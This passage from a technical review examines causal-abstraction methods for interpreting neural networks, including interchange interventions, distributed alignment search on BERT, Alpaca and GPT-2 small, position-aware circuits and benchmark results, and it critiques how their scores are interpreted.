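The researchers also tested whether a slightly different hypothesis would do better. They removed one or two of the four words from the comparison, or added one word from elsewhere in the sentences, and repeated the search. None of the alternatives held on a set larger than the original 383 examples, which they count as further support for the original hypothesis. Removing both adjectives reduces the largest set to 88 examples, but adding the noun of the premise's subject reduces it only to 372, and adding the premise's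 verb to 356.

We should expect narrow gaps because an extra word often doesn't change the predicted answer, so the two models agree on most swaps. The sizes also don't fall steadily as models differ more from the original. Removing the adjective in the second sentence leaves 157 examples, but removing the premise's noun as well brings the number back up to 316. It is therefore hard to tell from a small difference in size which model is closer to the truth.

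### Problems with the largest clique

The rule about informative pairs is a stronger safeguard for the MoNLI result than for the MQNLI result. In MoNLI, *lexrel* has two values, and changing it always changes the correct answer. A set of 98 examples with both values must therefore contain at least 97 informative pairs, and Geiger and colleagues report that each of their sets has many. In MQNLI, changing one comparison often leaves the answer the same, for example because another part of the sentence already settles it. The set of 383 examples contains 146,306 ordered pairs of different examples, and the rule requires only one of them to be informative. The number of swaps that test the explanation may be much higher, but a reader can't tell from the size of the set. The paper separately maps how often informative swaps succeed at each location.

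The search is also hard because finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-complete, which means that no known method is both exact and reliably fast on large graphs. A greedy search gives a lower bound, so the MoNLI sets may be smaller than the largest possible ones. The swaps have to be run before the search, and doubling the number of examples quadruples that work. This is why the second study used a sample of 1,000.

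Geiger himself later criticised the approach. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call the evaluation "too rigid", arguing that one failed swap results in total failure. This overstates the effect of a single failed swap, which removes only one of its two examples from the set, but even rare failures can make the set much smaller. Suppose an explanation is right for all 1,000 examples, but one swap in a hundred fails for unrelated reasons. IIA would be 0.99. Two examples share an edge only if the swaps succeed in both directions, so if the errors are independent, the largest clique will almost certainly contain fewer than a quarter of the examples. If one swap in twenty fails, it will contain no more than about 70.

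For 11 of BERT's 13 results on MQNLI, the largest set on which the hypothesis holds has between 55 and 141 examples. A set of that size could come from an explanation that is right nearly everywhere with scattered errors, or from one that is right on a small region and wrong outside it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real errors are unlikely to be independent, but we should draw different conclusions about BERT in the two cases. Unlike the size of the largest set, an average is hardly affected by scattered errors, but it doesn't show the region where the explanation is right. Pîslar and colleagues also divide up the inputs, but they require only a chosen minimum accuracy when they greedily assign inputs to different high-level models.

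The 383 examples have all passed their tests with one another, but even a perfect clique like this one doesn't show what its members have in common. The 13 nouns in the MoNLI set offer a clue, but they don't determine which examples belong. Testing whether a new sentence pair belongs with the 383 would take 766 more swaps, one in each direction with every member. Li and colleagues later trained classifiers to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to such a set.

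## Price comparison in Alpaca: explaining only some variables at some token positions

The BERT results held for particular sets of sentences, whereas the next explanations are limited to particular variables and token positions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They had Alpaca judge whether a price lies between two bounds. They scored explanations by their average success over many pairs of inputs and did not search for a set of inputs on which every swap succeeds.

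### The task and four ways to solve it

Each prompt gives Alpaca a price range and then an item's price, and Alpaca must say yes if the price is in the range and no otherwise. For a range of 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, the answer is yes for 3.50 and no for 9.50. All amounts are between 0.00 and 9.99, and the bounds of the range are 2.50 to 7.50 apart, because Alpaca makes too many errors outside these limits. Within them, it is right 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried mathematics, logic and other tasks on several open models, but mostly struggled to find any that the models did well.

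They proposed four high-level models that all solve the task perfectly but make different predictions about swaps. Suppose the base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is no for both.

- Left Boundary has one variable, which is true if the price is at least the lower bound. Its output rule combines that variable with a check of the upper bound. The variable is true in the source, and 1.50 is below 7.50, so swapping it should change the base's answer to yes.
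- Left and Right Boundary has a second variable, which is true if the price is at most the upper bound. Swapping the left variable alone should again give yes.
- Mid-point Distance answers yes if the price is no further from the middle of the bounds than half the distance between them. The aligned variable is the mid-point. With the source's mid-point of 6.00, the base price is 4.50 away, which is more than 2.50, so the answer should stay no.
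- Bracket Identity has one variable that holds both bounds. The base price is outside the source's bounds too, so the answer should stay no.

### Learning the size of the subspace

In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher must choose how many rotated coordinates to swap. Testing every possible number for a vector with 1,024 coordinates would take 1,024 runs. In this study, Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates together with the rotation.

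It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

$$M_i = \sigma\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b₁ and b₂ mark the start and end of the block of coordinates assigned to a variable. In a swap, coordinate i becomes a mixture of the source value, with weight M_i, and the base value, with the remaining weight. The number β controls how sharp the edges of the block are. If the block runs from 0 to 300 and β is 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 has a weight of 0.27. Gradual edges allow gradient descent to move the boundaries. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, which brings nearly every weight close to 0 or 1. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round the weights to exactly 0 or 1.

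In successful runs, a variable ended up with 5 to 10 percent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 coordinates, while its block shrank to nothing in failed runs.

Researchers using Boundless DAS must still choose which layers and tokens to search. Wu and colleagues searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched the token just before the price, where they expected to find nothing. They searched one token at a time because a joint rotation of ten tokens would need more than 1.6 billion learned parameters.

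### Which models fit, and where

| High-level model | Highest IIA at any location | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Both boundary models scored at or above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would otherwise get wrong. The scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest over many locations and comes from the best of three training runs.

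For the two boundary models, high scores occurred in the lower layers around the price and in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. At layer 10 and token 75, just after the price, Left and Right Boundary scored 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. Scores dropped suddenly at tokens 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca has finished both comparisons by about layer 10 at token 75, and that later layers copy the results to the last token, where Alpaca produces its answer. The other two models had middling scores at every position.

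The evidence against Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity is weaker than it looks in the table. In the prompt, the bounds come before the price, and each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. Alpaca could therefore compute the mid-point, or store the two bounds together, at a token before the price and use the result at later tokens. The search didn't include those earlier positions, apart from the control token, but it did include every position where a comparison with the price could first appear. The low scores are evidence that no single token from the price onward holds the mid-point or the bracket, at least in the layers searched.

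### What success with one variable establishes

Marginalising the right-hand variable in Left and Right Boundary gives Left Boundary. If the two-variable model were exact, the one-variable model would be exact too, but the success of the one-variable model doesn't show that the two-variable model is exact.

A perfect score for Left Boundary would support two claims: that some subspace at the chosen location encodes whether the price is at least the lower bound, and that the rest of the network uses that information together with the base's own price and upper bound. The example above is a demanding test of both claims because Alpaca would still answer "no" under most alternatives, such as if the subspace held the source's price, bounds or final answer, or if the swap had no effect.

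The score would not show how Alpaca compares the digits of the price with those of the lower bound, or how it checks the upper bound. Alpaca might have a separate true-or-false variable for the upper bound, or it might subtract one amount from the other. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out, IIA depends only on the high-level model's output after a swap, not on the rules that produce it. Replacing the upper-bound check in Left Boundary with any other procedure that gives the same answers would therefore leave the score unchanged. The evidence that Alpaca has a separate upper-bound variable comes from the two-variable model's 0.86.

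Successfully explaining one variable still rules out some accounts of the whole computation. If Alpaca used only the distance from the mid-point, no part of it would represent the lower-bound comparison by itself, and the swap from the example should fail. The explanation also lets us predict that if we set the left variable to true, Alpaca will output "yes" for any price up to the upper bound, including prices below the lower bound.

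### Changed bounds, added sentences and new answers

Wu and colleagues next tested whether alignments learned on one kind of prompt also work on others.

To test whether an alignment works with new bounds, they trained a Left Boundary alignment on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, then applied it to prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the first set and 0.95 on the second, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on each. This is good evidence that the subspace holds a comparison with the prompt's lower bound, because a subspace that only recorded whether a price exceeds 5.49 would fail on the second set. For example, a price of 4.00 is below the lower bound in the first set but above it in the second.

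They also put one of twenty irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The highest IIA for Left and Right Boundary was 0.83, and the pattern of IIA across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the pattern for the original prompts.

In a third test, the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The highest IIA was again 0.83, but the correlation with the original pattern fell to 0.87. It rose to 0.92 when Wu and colleagues left out the top three layers at the last token. Alpaca apparently combines the comparisons with the answer words only near the end of its computation, so an alignment learned there depends on those words.

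An untrained copy of LLaMA failed all of these tests, although alignments found in it had reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on the original prompts.

The result for prompts that Alpaca gets wrong is harder to interpret. On 1,000 of them, the highest IIA for Left and Right Boundary was 0.71. Wu and colleagues compare this with Alpaca's accuracy of zero on those prompts, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is the wrong baseline, because a swap that does nothing would score well above it. There are only two possible answers, so when the high-level model predicts that a swap changes the correct answer, it predicts the wrong answer that Alpaca already gives. A swap that does nothing would therefore pass on all of these informative pairs, which are probably about half of the total, and score about 0.5. The score of 0.71 is above that baseline,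 but by much less than it is above zero.

### When a variable changes position

An alignment in a language model specifies a layer, a token position and a subspace. In the price task, every prompt has the same wording and every amount has three digits, so token 75 plays the same role in every prompt. Adding a sentence shifts the tokens after it, so "the token just after the price" would describe the location better than "token 75".

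Identifying a token by a fixed position number can make a correct explanation look partial. Suppose a network always stores a variable just after the price, but half of the prompts contain an extra word before the price. Any one position number is then right for at most half of the prompts. If researchers pair prompts at random, a number that is right for half of them is right for both base and source in only a quarter of the swaps. The other swaps copy from the wrong token, overwrite the wrong token, or both. The explanation would seem to hold only for prompts of one length, even though the network does the same thing for all of them.

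Sometimes a position in one prompt has no match in the other. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), one prompt has 166 tokens and the other 142, because only the first includes a constraint about an eight-month time horizon. The researchers use section markers to line up the remaining text, but the 24 tokens of the constraint have no counterpart, so an ordinary swap can't test them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies DAS to seven languages. German and Dutch put embedded verbs at the end of the clause, so the study tests the verb-phrase position only in the other five.

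Even a correctly matched position may hold only part of the relevant information. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe a film review in which both an adjective and a verb express the reviewer's opinion. They replaced the network's state at one of the two words, at layer 2, with its state from a review of the opposite kind. This moved the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer did, because the network still used the other word. A low IIA at one token could therefore mean either that the variable is absent or that the network also gets the information from elsewhere.

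### Position-aware circuits

Token position also matters in the study of circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Unlike a high-level causal model, it need not specify what each component computes. Automatic methods usually score each connection by how much the output changes when the connection's value is replaced with its value from another input, and they add the scores over all tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that result from adding the scores. If a connection scores +10 at one token and −9 at another, its total is only 1, although it matters at both. A connection with a small effect at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

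They measured both errors in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. To measure the effect of cancellation, they ranked the connections with one method that it affects and one that it doesn't, then compared the top 1 percent of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1 percent of their members, compared with only 3.9 percent when they used the same method on different samples of prompts. For the overrating of small, widespread effects, the corresponding figures were 17.5 and 3.6 percent.

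Their alternative keeps positions separate and works on prompts of different lengths.

1. Divide every prompt into labelled spans. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span for the subject, although they differ in length.
2. Score each connection at each token, including the connections through which information moves from one token to another.
3. Add up the scores within each span, or between each pair of spans, and average over the prompts.
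4. Build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections between spans, and translate it back into the tokens of each prompt.

One of their tests uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. The position-aware circuits matched the network about as well as the ordinary ones did, but with orders of magnitude fewer connections. A language model that proposed spans from the text alone put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When it was also told which tokens most affected GPT-2's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed spans did. Small circuits matched the network better with these spans.

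Scores of opposite sign can still cancel within a span. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so the method couldn't treat English and German sentences together if their verbs come in different places. Haklay and colleagues note that DAS already lets researchers test hypotheses about position, but they don't compare its results with and without positional information.

### Benchmark results for single variables

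In the MIB benchmark's track for locating single variables, Mueller and colleagues let each entry choose the token separately for each prompt, because even in a simple multiple-choice question the position of the correct answer depends on the length of the question. In their own baseline tests, they tried the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct choice. Applying an explanation at the correct letter to a new question requires knowing the answer first.

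The table gives the IIA at the best layer for DAS, followed in brackets by the score for swapping the whole vector.

| Variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the right answer among four choices | 0.93 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.68) | 1.00 (0.99) |
| Letter of the right answer | 0.97 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.95 (0.99) |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 0.35 (0.35) | 0.65 (0.45) | not tested |

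Swapping each of the two multiple-choice variables should have a different effect. If the source's right answer is in fourth place, swapping in that place should make the network give the base's fourth letter, whereas swapping in the answer's letter should make it give the source's letter. DAS largely separates the two variables.

Results for the carried 1 were much worse. In 17 + 25 there is a 1 to carry, and in 30 + 47 there isn't, so swapping this variable from the second sum into the first should change 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's result no better than chance and find only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the networks may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. They searched only the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so the variable could also be at another token.

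Later entries have improved the multiple-choice results more than the carry result. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. The best score for the place of the right answer in Llama rose from 0.91 to 0.94, but the score for the carried 1 stayed at 0.65. The organisers warn that such flexible methods might learn a variable themselves instead of finding one in the network, a concern that also applies to other learned subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reduces this risk by learning its features without the high-level model and then using that model only to choose among them. It was often competitive with supervised methods on the place of the right answer and on facts about cities.

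The choice of token can also be learned during training. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to find the positions that hold a concept, and had the best results at the time for separating facts about cities in Llama3-8B. This removes the need to search by hand, but gives the method another way to fit the test. Its developers designed it partly to limit the risk of adding information that the original network lacks.

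## Addition and Boolean logic in GPT-2 small: a different model for each set of inputs

The searches on BERT were for inputs on which a single high-level model holds, so they left the other inputs unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues tried to explain more inputs by using different high-level models for different sets of inputs. They further trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, on two tasks with few enough possible inputs that they could test them all. One task is to add three numbers, and the other is to work out whether a logical expression is true.

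### Seven models of three-number addition

Each addition prompt has the form "X+Y+Z=", with numbers from 1 to 10, so there are 1,000 inputs. After training on 2,560 examples, GPT-2 gets every sum right.

Pîslar and colleagues wrote down seven high-level models. Each has one intermediate variable, P, which holds one of the numbers or a sum of several, and each adds whatever P leaves out at the end. All seven give the correct totals, so only swaps can tell them apart. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 6, 9), they predict seven different outputs:

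| Model | What P holds | Output after swapping P |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Y | Y | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| Z | Z | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| X + Y | X + Y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| X + Z | X + Z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| Y + Z | Y + Z | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| X + Y + Z | the total | 19 |

If the X, Y and Z models all hold at some layer, GPT-2 has kept the three numbers separate up to that layer. One model alone is not enough to show this. The X model, for example, also holds if GPT-2 has already added Y and Z and kept only X separate.

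### How far the addition has got at each layer

Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for P at every layer, in a subspace of 256 coordinates. They rotated the vectors of all six tokens together, 4,608 numbers in total, so they could find a variable spread over several tokens. The search in Alpaca could not find such a variable because it took one token at a time. Subspaces of 64 and 128 coordinates gave similar results.

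Up to layer 4, the X, Y and Z models all have high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). At layer 11, only the X + Y + Z model still works. In between, the other six have partial scores that change gradually from layer to layer, and the X + Y model and the Z model do best. Both should hold if GPT-2 has added X and Y but not yet Z. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this order comes from GPT-2's architecture, which lets it use X but not Z when it processes Y, because Z comes later in the prompt.

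The X + Y + Z model scores perfectly at every layer, including the first few, where the three numbers are still separate. Its subspace at those layers can contain all three numbers, and swapping them all produces the source's total, as the model predicts. The X + Y model can pass in the same way wherever X and Y are still separate. Its success is therefore evidence of addition only at layers where the X and Y models fail.

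Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the partial scores that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs. At layer 7, for example, GPT-2 might already have added X and Y for some inputs while still holding them separately for others. This is a reasonable guess, but the average scores don't establish it, because they would also be partial if GPT-2 did the same thing for every input and the swap transferred the variable imperfectly.

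### Combined models

A combined model divides the inputs into regions Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, and uses a different simple model in each. It has all the intermediate variables of all the simple models. If V is a variable from model j, and F is the rule that computes it there, the combined model's rule F* is

$$F^{*}_V = \begin{cases} F^{\,j}_V & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

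where ∅ is a null value, meaning that the variable is switched off. The output rule also depends on the region and uses only the variables that are switched on.

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the definition by splitting the inputs according to X. If X is 3 or less, the combined model adds X and Y first. If X is 4, 5 or 6, it adds Y and Z first. If X is 7 or more, it computes X + Y + Z directly. For (2, 5, 8), the variable for X + Y is 7, the other two variables are null, and the output is 7 + 8 = 15. For (5, 5, 8), the variable for Y + Z is 13, and the output is 5 + 13 = 18. They invented this split rather than finding it in GPT-2.

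### Strength and faithfulness

The X + Y + Z model makes no claim about how GPT-2 arrives at the total, so Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it assigns to other models:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X of 7 or more and go to the trivial model, so the strength is 0.6.

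Pîslar and colleagues use IIA to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the network's actual procedure. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of zero. Assigning every input to the X + Y model gives a strength of 1, and faithfulness is then that model's IIA over all inputs. Moving the inputs that the X + Y model explains poorly to the trivial model raises faithfulness but leaves fewer inputs explained. The method therefore sets a minimum faithfulness, λ, and maximizes strength subject to that minimum.

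Strength doesn't measure how much an explanation claims about each input. An input counts the same whether it is assigned a model in which GPT-2 has kept X separate or one in which it has added X and Y. At layer 4, the X model would have a strength near 1 for claiming little more than that X is still present. The definition also relies on researchers to recognise which model is trivial. A model with P = 2(X + Y + Z) and an output of P/2 would be just as uninformative as the total, yet it would have full strength if nobody labelled it trivial. Strength is therefore most meaningful for comparing models that make similar claims.

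### Evaluation graphs and the greedy assignment

For each candidate model, Pîslar and colleagues run every swap and record the results in an evaluation graph. As in the interchange graph, each input is a node. An edge has weight 1 if the swaps between two inputs pass in both directions, 0.5 if only one passes, and 0 if both fail. For addition, each graph covers 499,500 pairs and so 999,000 swaps. The IIA on any set of n inputs is the average weight over its pairs:

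$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{2\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{n(n-1)}$$

In one of the paper's illustrations, each of the three numbers is either 1 or 2, which gives eight inputs. The node for (2, 2, 1) has no edges, so that input probably needs a different model from the other seven.

The method then assigns the inputs greedily:

1. For each candidate model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph, best first.
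2. Go down the list and add an input to the model's region if the region's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Find the model with the largest region, and assign those inputs to it.
4. Remove those inputs from all the graphs, and repeat with the rest.
5. When no model can take any more inputs, assign the remainder to the trivial model.

The paper works through a small case with eight inputs, two candidate models and a λ of 0.4. The first model's graph has a total weight of 8 over 28 pairs, so its IIA on all eight inputs is only 0.29. Going down the sorted list gives a region of five inputs with an IIA of 0.45. The second model's graph has no edges among the other three inputs, so they go to the trivial model. The result has a strength of 5/8, or about 62 percent.

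If λ is 1, each region has to be a consistent set. Geiger and colleagues applied this criterion to BERT. Pîslar and colleagues call it too rigid, but their own method is more flexible only at lower thresholds, and its most striking results come from setting λ to 1.

### Results at layer 7 and layer 10

For addition, Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 7 with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the higher thresholds, combining the X + Y model with the X or Y model explains more inputs than any of these models alone. The same is true of combining the Z model with the Y + Z or X + Z model. Combining all the candidate models explains the most inputs. At 0.8, combining models no longer has an advantage.

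Most of these combinations pair a model of one number with a model of a sum that includes it. According to the paper, GPT-2 is further along with the addition for some inputs than for others at layer 7. But if X and Y were both still separate for some inputs, the X + Y model should pass on those inputs too, provided its subspace contains both numbers. The inputs on which only the X model passes therefore need another explanation. GPT-2 may have added Y and Z first for them, or it may store X and Y outside the subspace that DAS found for the X + Y model.

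The second task uses expressions of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates its input or leaves it unchanged. This gives 64 inputs, and GPT-2 again learned to answer all of them correctly.

There are two obvious ways to solve such an expression. For example, when X and Y are both true, one can solve not(not X and Y) from the inside out. X′ = not X is false, so "X′ and Y" is false, and the outer "not" makes the result true. The other way is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inward, which turns "and" into "or" and negates both sides. The left side, called V, becomes true and the right side becomes false, and "true or false" is true. Pîslar and colleagues defined 12 models with one intermediate variable each, taken from the inputs and the steps of these two procedures, plus a trivial model that has only the final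 answer.

The models' scores begin to differ at layer 10. At 100 percent faithfulness in that layer, each model used in a combination covers at most half of the inputs on its own. Combining the X′ model with either the X model or the OP₂ model covers 75 percent, and combining the OP₂ model with the V model covers 88 percent. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every model and every combination covers all 64 inputs.

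The difference must disappear at some threshold, because once a single model averages 0.8 over all the inputs, the method assigns it every input and leaves none for a second model. A combination also can't explain less than its best member, because the first round assigns that member its largest region. The important comparison is therefore between how much a second model adds and how much it would add if the explanation were wrong.

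### What a swap with no effect would score

For many pairs in the Boolean task, a swap should not change the answer. Whatever X is, an "and" is false if its right-hand side is false, and an "or" is true if its right-hand side is true. As a result, X makes no difference in 32 of the 64 inputs. Even when X does matter, half of the sources have the same X as the base. The X model therefore predicts a changed answer for only about a quarter of the swaps, and a swap that does nothing would have an IIA of about 0.75.

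A swap that does nothing also produces large regions. It passes every time between the 32 inputs where X makes no difference, so these inputs form a consistent set covering 50 percent of the task. X′ always matters in the other 32 inputs, but 16 of them have the same value of X′. Swapping equal values should change nothing, so those 16 can form a second region, explained by the X′ model. Together the two regions contain 48 inputs, or 75 percent of the task.

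| Models used at 100 percent faithfulness | Reported strength | Strength with a do-nothing swap |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 50 percent or less | 50 percent |
| X and X′ | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| OP₂ and X′ | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| OP₂ and V | 88 percent | 75 percent |

The 75 percent figure is therefore no evidence for two computational states, because swapping subspaces that don't affect GPT-2's output would produce it too. The 88 percent figure can't come from such do-nothing swaps, because it amounts to 56 inputs, eight more than they could cover. The results at 0.8 also suggest that the swaps have some effect, since they cover all the inputs at that threshold, while do-nothing swaps would cover a little over 80 percent. These margins are narrow for a task with 64 inputs.

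Addition is much less exposed to this problem. Two random inputs have the same X only 10 percent of the time, and at most 100 inputs share the same sum of any two of the numbers. At a threshold of 1, do-nothing swaps could give at most a region of 100 inputs to one model and 200 to a pair of models, so any higher strength must come from swaps that have an effect.

### Swaps between regions

The method scores each model only on swaps within its own region. In the invented example, swaps within the first region and swaps within the second together make up 18 percent of the million possible combinations of base and source. Another 16 percent are within the trivial region. The remaining 66 percent have their base in one region and their source in another.

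The combined model can't predict the results of those swaps. Suppose the base is (2, 5, 8), where the variable for X + Y is switched on, and the source is (5, 9, 7), where it is null. After the source's value is copied into the base, the output rule has to add null and 8, which is undefined. GPT-2 would still output a number after the corresponding swap, but whatever the number was, it wouldn't count against the explanation.

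This also affects the reported strengths. Two regions covering 75 percent of the Boolean inputs contain only 27 to 31 percent of the swaps, depending on how the inputs divide between them. The combination that covers 88 percent of the inputs contains about 38 percent of the swaps. Someone who reads that a combined model explains 88 percent of the inputs with perfect faithfulness could easily assume that it passed far more tests.

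The null value causes a second difficulty, which concerns the alignment. In the invented example, (2, 5, 8) and (5, 2, 8) have the same X + Y. The variable is 7 for the first input and null for the second, because X = 5 falls in another region. If the aligned subspace holds only the sum, it is in the same state for both inputs, and one state can't represent both 7 and null. The combined model would be an exact abstraction only if the subspace also recorded which region the input belongs to. Pîslar and colleagues reuse the subspaces that DAS found separately for each simple model, so the procedure doesn't ensure that the region is recorded. Those subspaces may also overlap, for example when two models both use X, although the definition of an alignment requires separate parts for separate variables.

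One repair would be to compute each variable for every input and use the base's region to choose which variable the output depends on. With base (2, 5, 8) and source (5, 9, 7), the source's X + Y would be 14, so the combined model would predict 14 + 8 = 22. Testing this would take no new swaps, because each evaluation graph already covers every pair of inputs, and Pîslar and colleagues have released their code. If most swaps between regions passed, the boundary would matter only for the base. If most failed, there would be better evidence that GPT-2 is in different states in the two regions. Li and colleagues compared swaps within and between regions in their own experiments and found that accuracy was low between regions.

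Another option is to merge causal models that share a substructure, which Englberger and Dhami (2026) study in *One Model to Rule Them All*. They work with Bayesian networks rather than neural networks. Pîslar and colleagues require their models to share inputs and outputs but to have distinct intermediate variables, so a source input from one region cannot supply a value for an intermediate variable in the model used for a base input from another.

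### Regions without different procedures

A network that follows a single procedure can still produce two regions. For example, a network could treat all addition inputs alike and round its total to the nearest whole number. If part of X's contribution were stored elsewhere, a swap of X might transfer only 89 percent of the difference between source and base. Changing X from 2 to 5 would then raise the total by 2.67, which rounds to the predicted 3. Changing X from 2 to 10 would raise it by 7.12, which rounds to 7 instead of the predicted 8, so the swap would fail. Swaps would succeed whenever the two values of X differ by 4 or less.

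This imaginary network has an IIA of 0.70 for the X model. All swaps pass within the 500 inputs with X from 1 to 5, and within the 500 with X from 6 to 10. A researcher could easily conclude that the network uses one method for small numbers and another for large ones, when it uses a single method and the alignment is slightly off.

A simple control would be to assign the same model to two regions. If the X model used twice explains as many inputs as the X model and the X + Y model together, the gain comes from dropping the swaps between regions. Pîslar and colleagues compare combinations only with single models used once, so their results don't separate the effect of dropping these swaps from the effect of adding a second model.

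Restricting the inputs can also make two hypotheses indistinguishable. If OP₂ is the same for every input in a region, swapping X and swapping X′ have the same predicted effect. If Y is the same throughout a region of the addition task, the X model and the X + Y model predict the same result for every swap. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues more generally that if two variables are always equal on the inputs under consideration, causal abstraction can't determine which of them produces the output. To show that two regions need different models, one would have to report how well each model does on the other's region and check that the inputs there vary enough to distinguish the models.

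### Choosing regions and testing them on the same swaps

The greedy method picks regions from the evaluation graph and reports their IIA from the same graph, and any search for inputs that pass will find some. DAS had also already used some of these swaps to learn the alignments. It trained on 4,096 pairs for the Boolean task, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form, and on 256,000 pairs for addition.

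Pîslar and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Their graphs cover every possible input, so a region in which every swap passes is a complete result about those inputs and subspaces. Luck alone is also unlikely to produce regions as large as theirs. If each pair of Boolean inputs had a 75 percent chance of an edge, independently of the others, the largest consistent set would contain about 15 or 16 of the 64 inputs. The failures in a trained network aren't independent, though, and the structure of the task can give even the do-nothing swap a consistent set twice that size.

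They can also defend the restriction to regions. If GPT-2 is in a different computational state for different inputs, there is no reason to expect its activations to be interchangeable across those states, and assigning a null value acknowledges this. They present the two tasks only as proofs of concept.

Both replies would be stronger if a rule defined each region. The invented split at 3 and 6 has a rule, but the regions that the greedy method finds are only lists of inputs, like the sets of examples in the BERT studies. For addition, a list can have up to 1,000 entries. With so much freedom in assigning inputs, the combined model is no longer the small, readable model that causal abstraction was meant to provide. The lack of a rule matters little when researchers can enumerate every input, but they can't do that for ordinary language.

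Later work has started to supply such rules, such as the classifiers of Li and colleagues, and to test explanations on new data. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) follow Pîslar and colleagues in combining three causal models, but replace the switch between regions with learned weights. They fit those weights on 70 percent of their data and keep the rest for validation and testing.

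## A logical formula and the languages of cities: finding where an explanation holds

Like Pîslar and colleagues, Li and colleagues search for regions of the inputs, but they work with one high-level model at a time and then look for a description of each region they find. A good description can show what the high-level model is missing. They tried this on a logical formula, on facts about cities, and on lists of people and objects, where they rediscovered a failure that others had found by hand.

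### Four steps from a score to a region

The method goes as follows.

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Pick a high-level variable, and find a place in the network that might hold it, either with distributed alignment search (DAS) or by swapping whole vectors.
3. Run the swaps between all pairs of sampled inputs, build the interchange graph, and divide the inputs into regions.
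4. Train a classifier to predict an input's region from its features.

In the third step, Li and colleagues look for near-cliques, in which at least 98 percent of the pairs have an edge, instead of the full cliques that Geiger and colleagues sought in BERT. The search builds a set from each of the ten inputs with the most edges, repeatedly adding the input that keeps this percentage highest and stopping when any further addition would take it below 98. It then keeps the largest set, removes those inputs from the graph, and begins again. The researcher sets a maximum number of regions. The remaining inputs form the last region, and the swaps in it don't have to pass.

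A search like this tends to add a few inputs that don't belong in the region. If 300 inputs form a perfect clique and have no edges to any others, the search will still add three outsiders before the density falls too low. A density of about 98 percent inside a region therefore mostly reflects the threshold.

For the fourth step, Li and colleagues use two kinds of features. Some are labels that a person chose, such as whether part of a formula is true. The others come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to something recognisable. The classifier is trained on 80 percent of the inputs and tested on predicting the regions of the other 20 percent.

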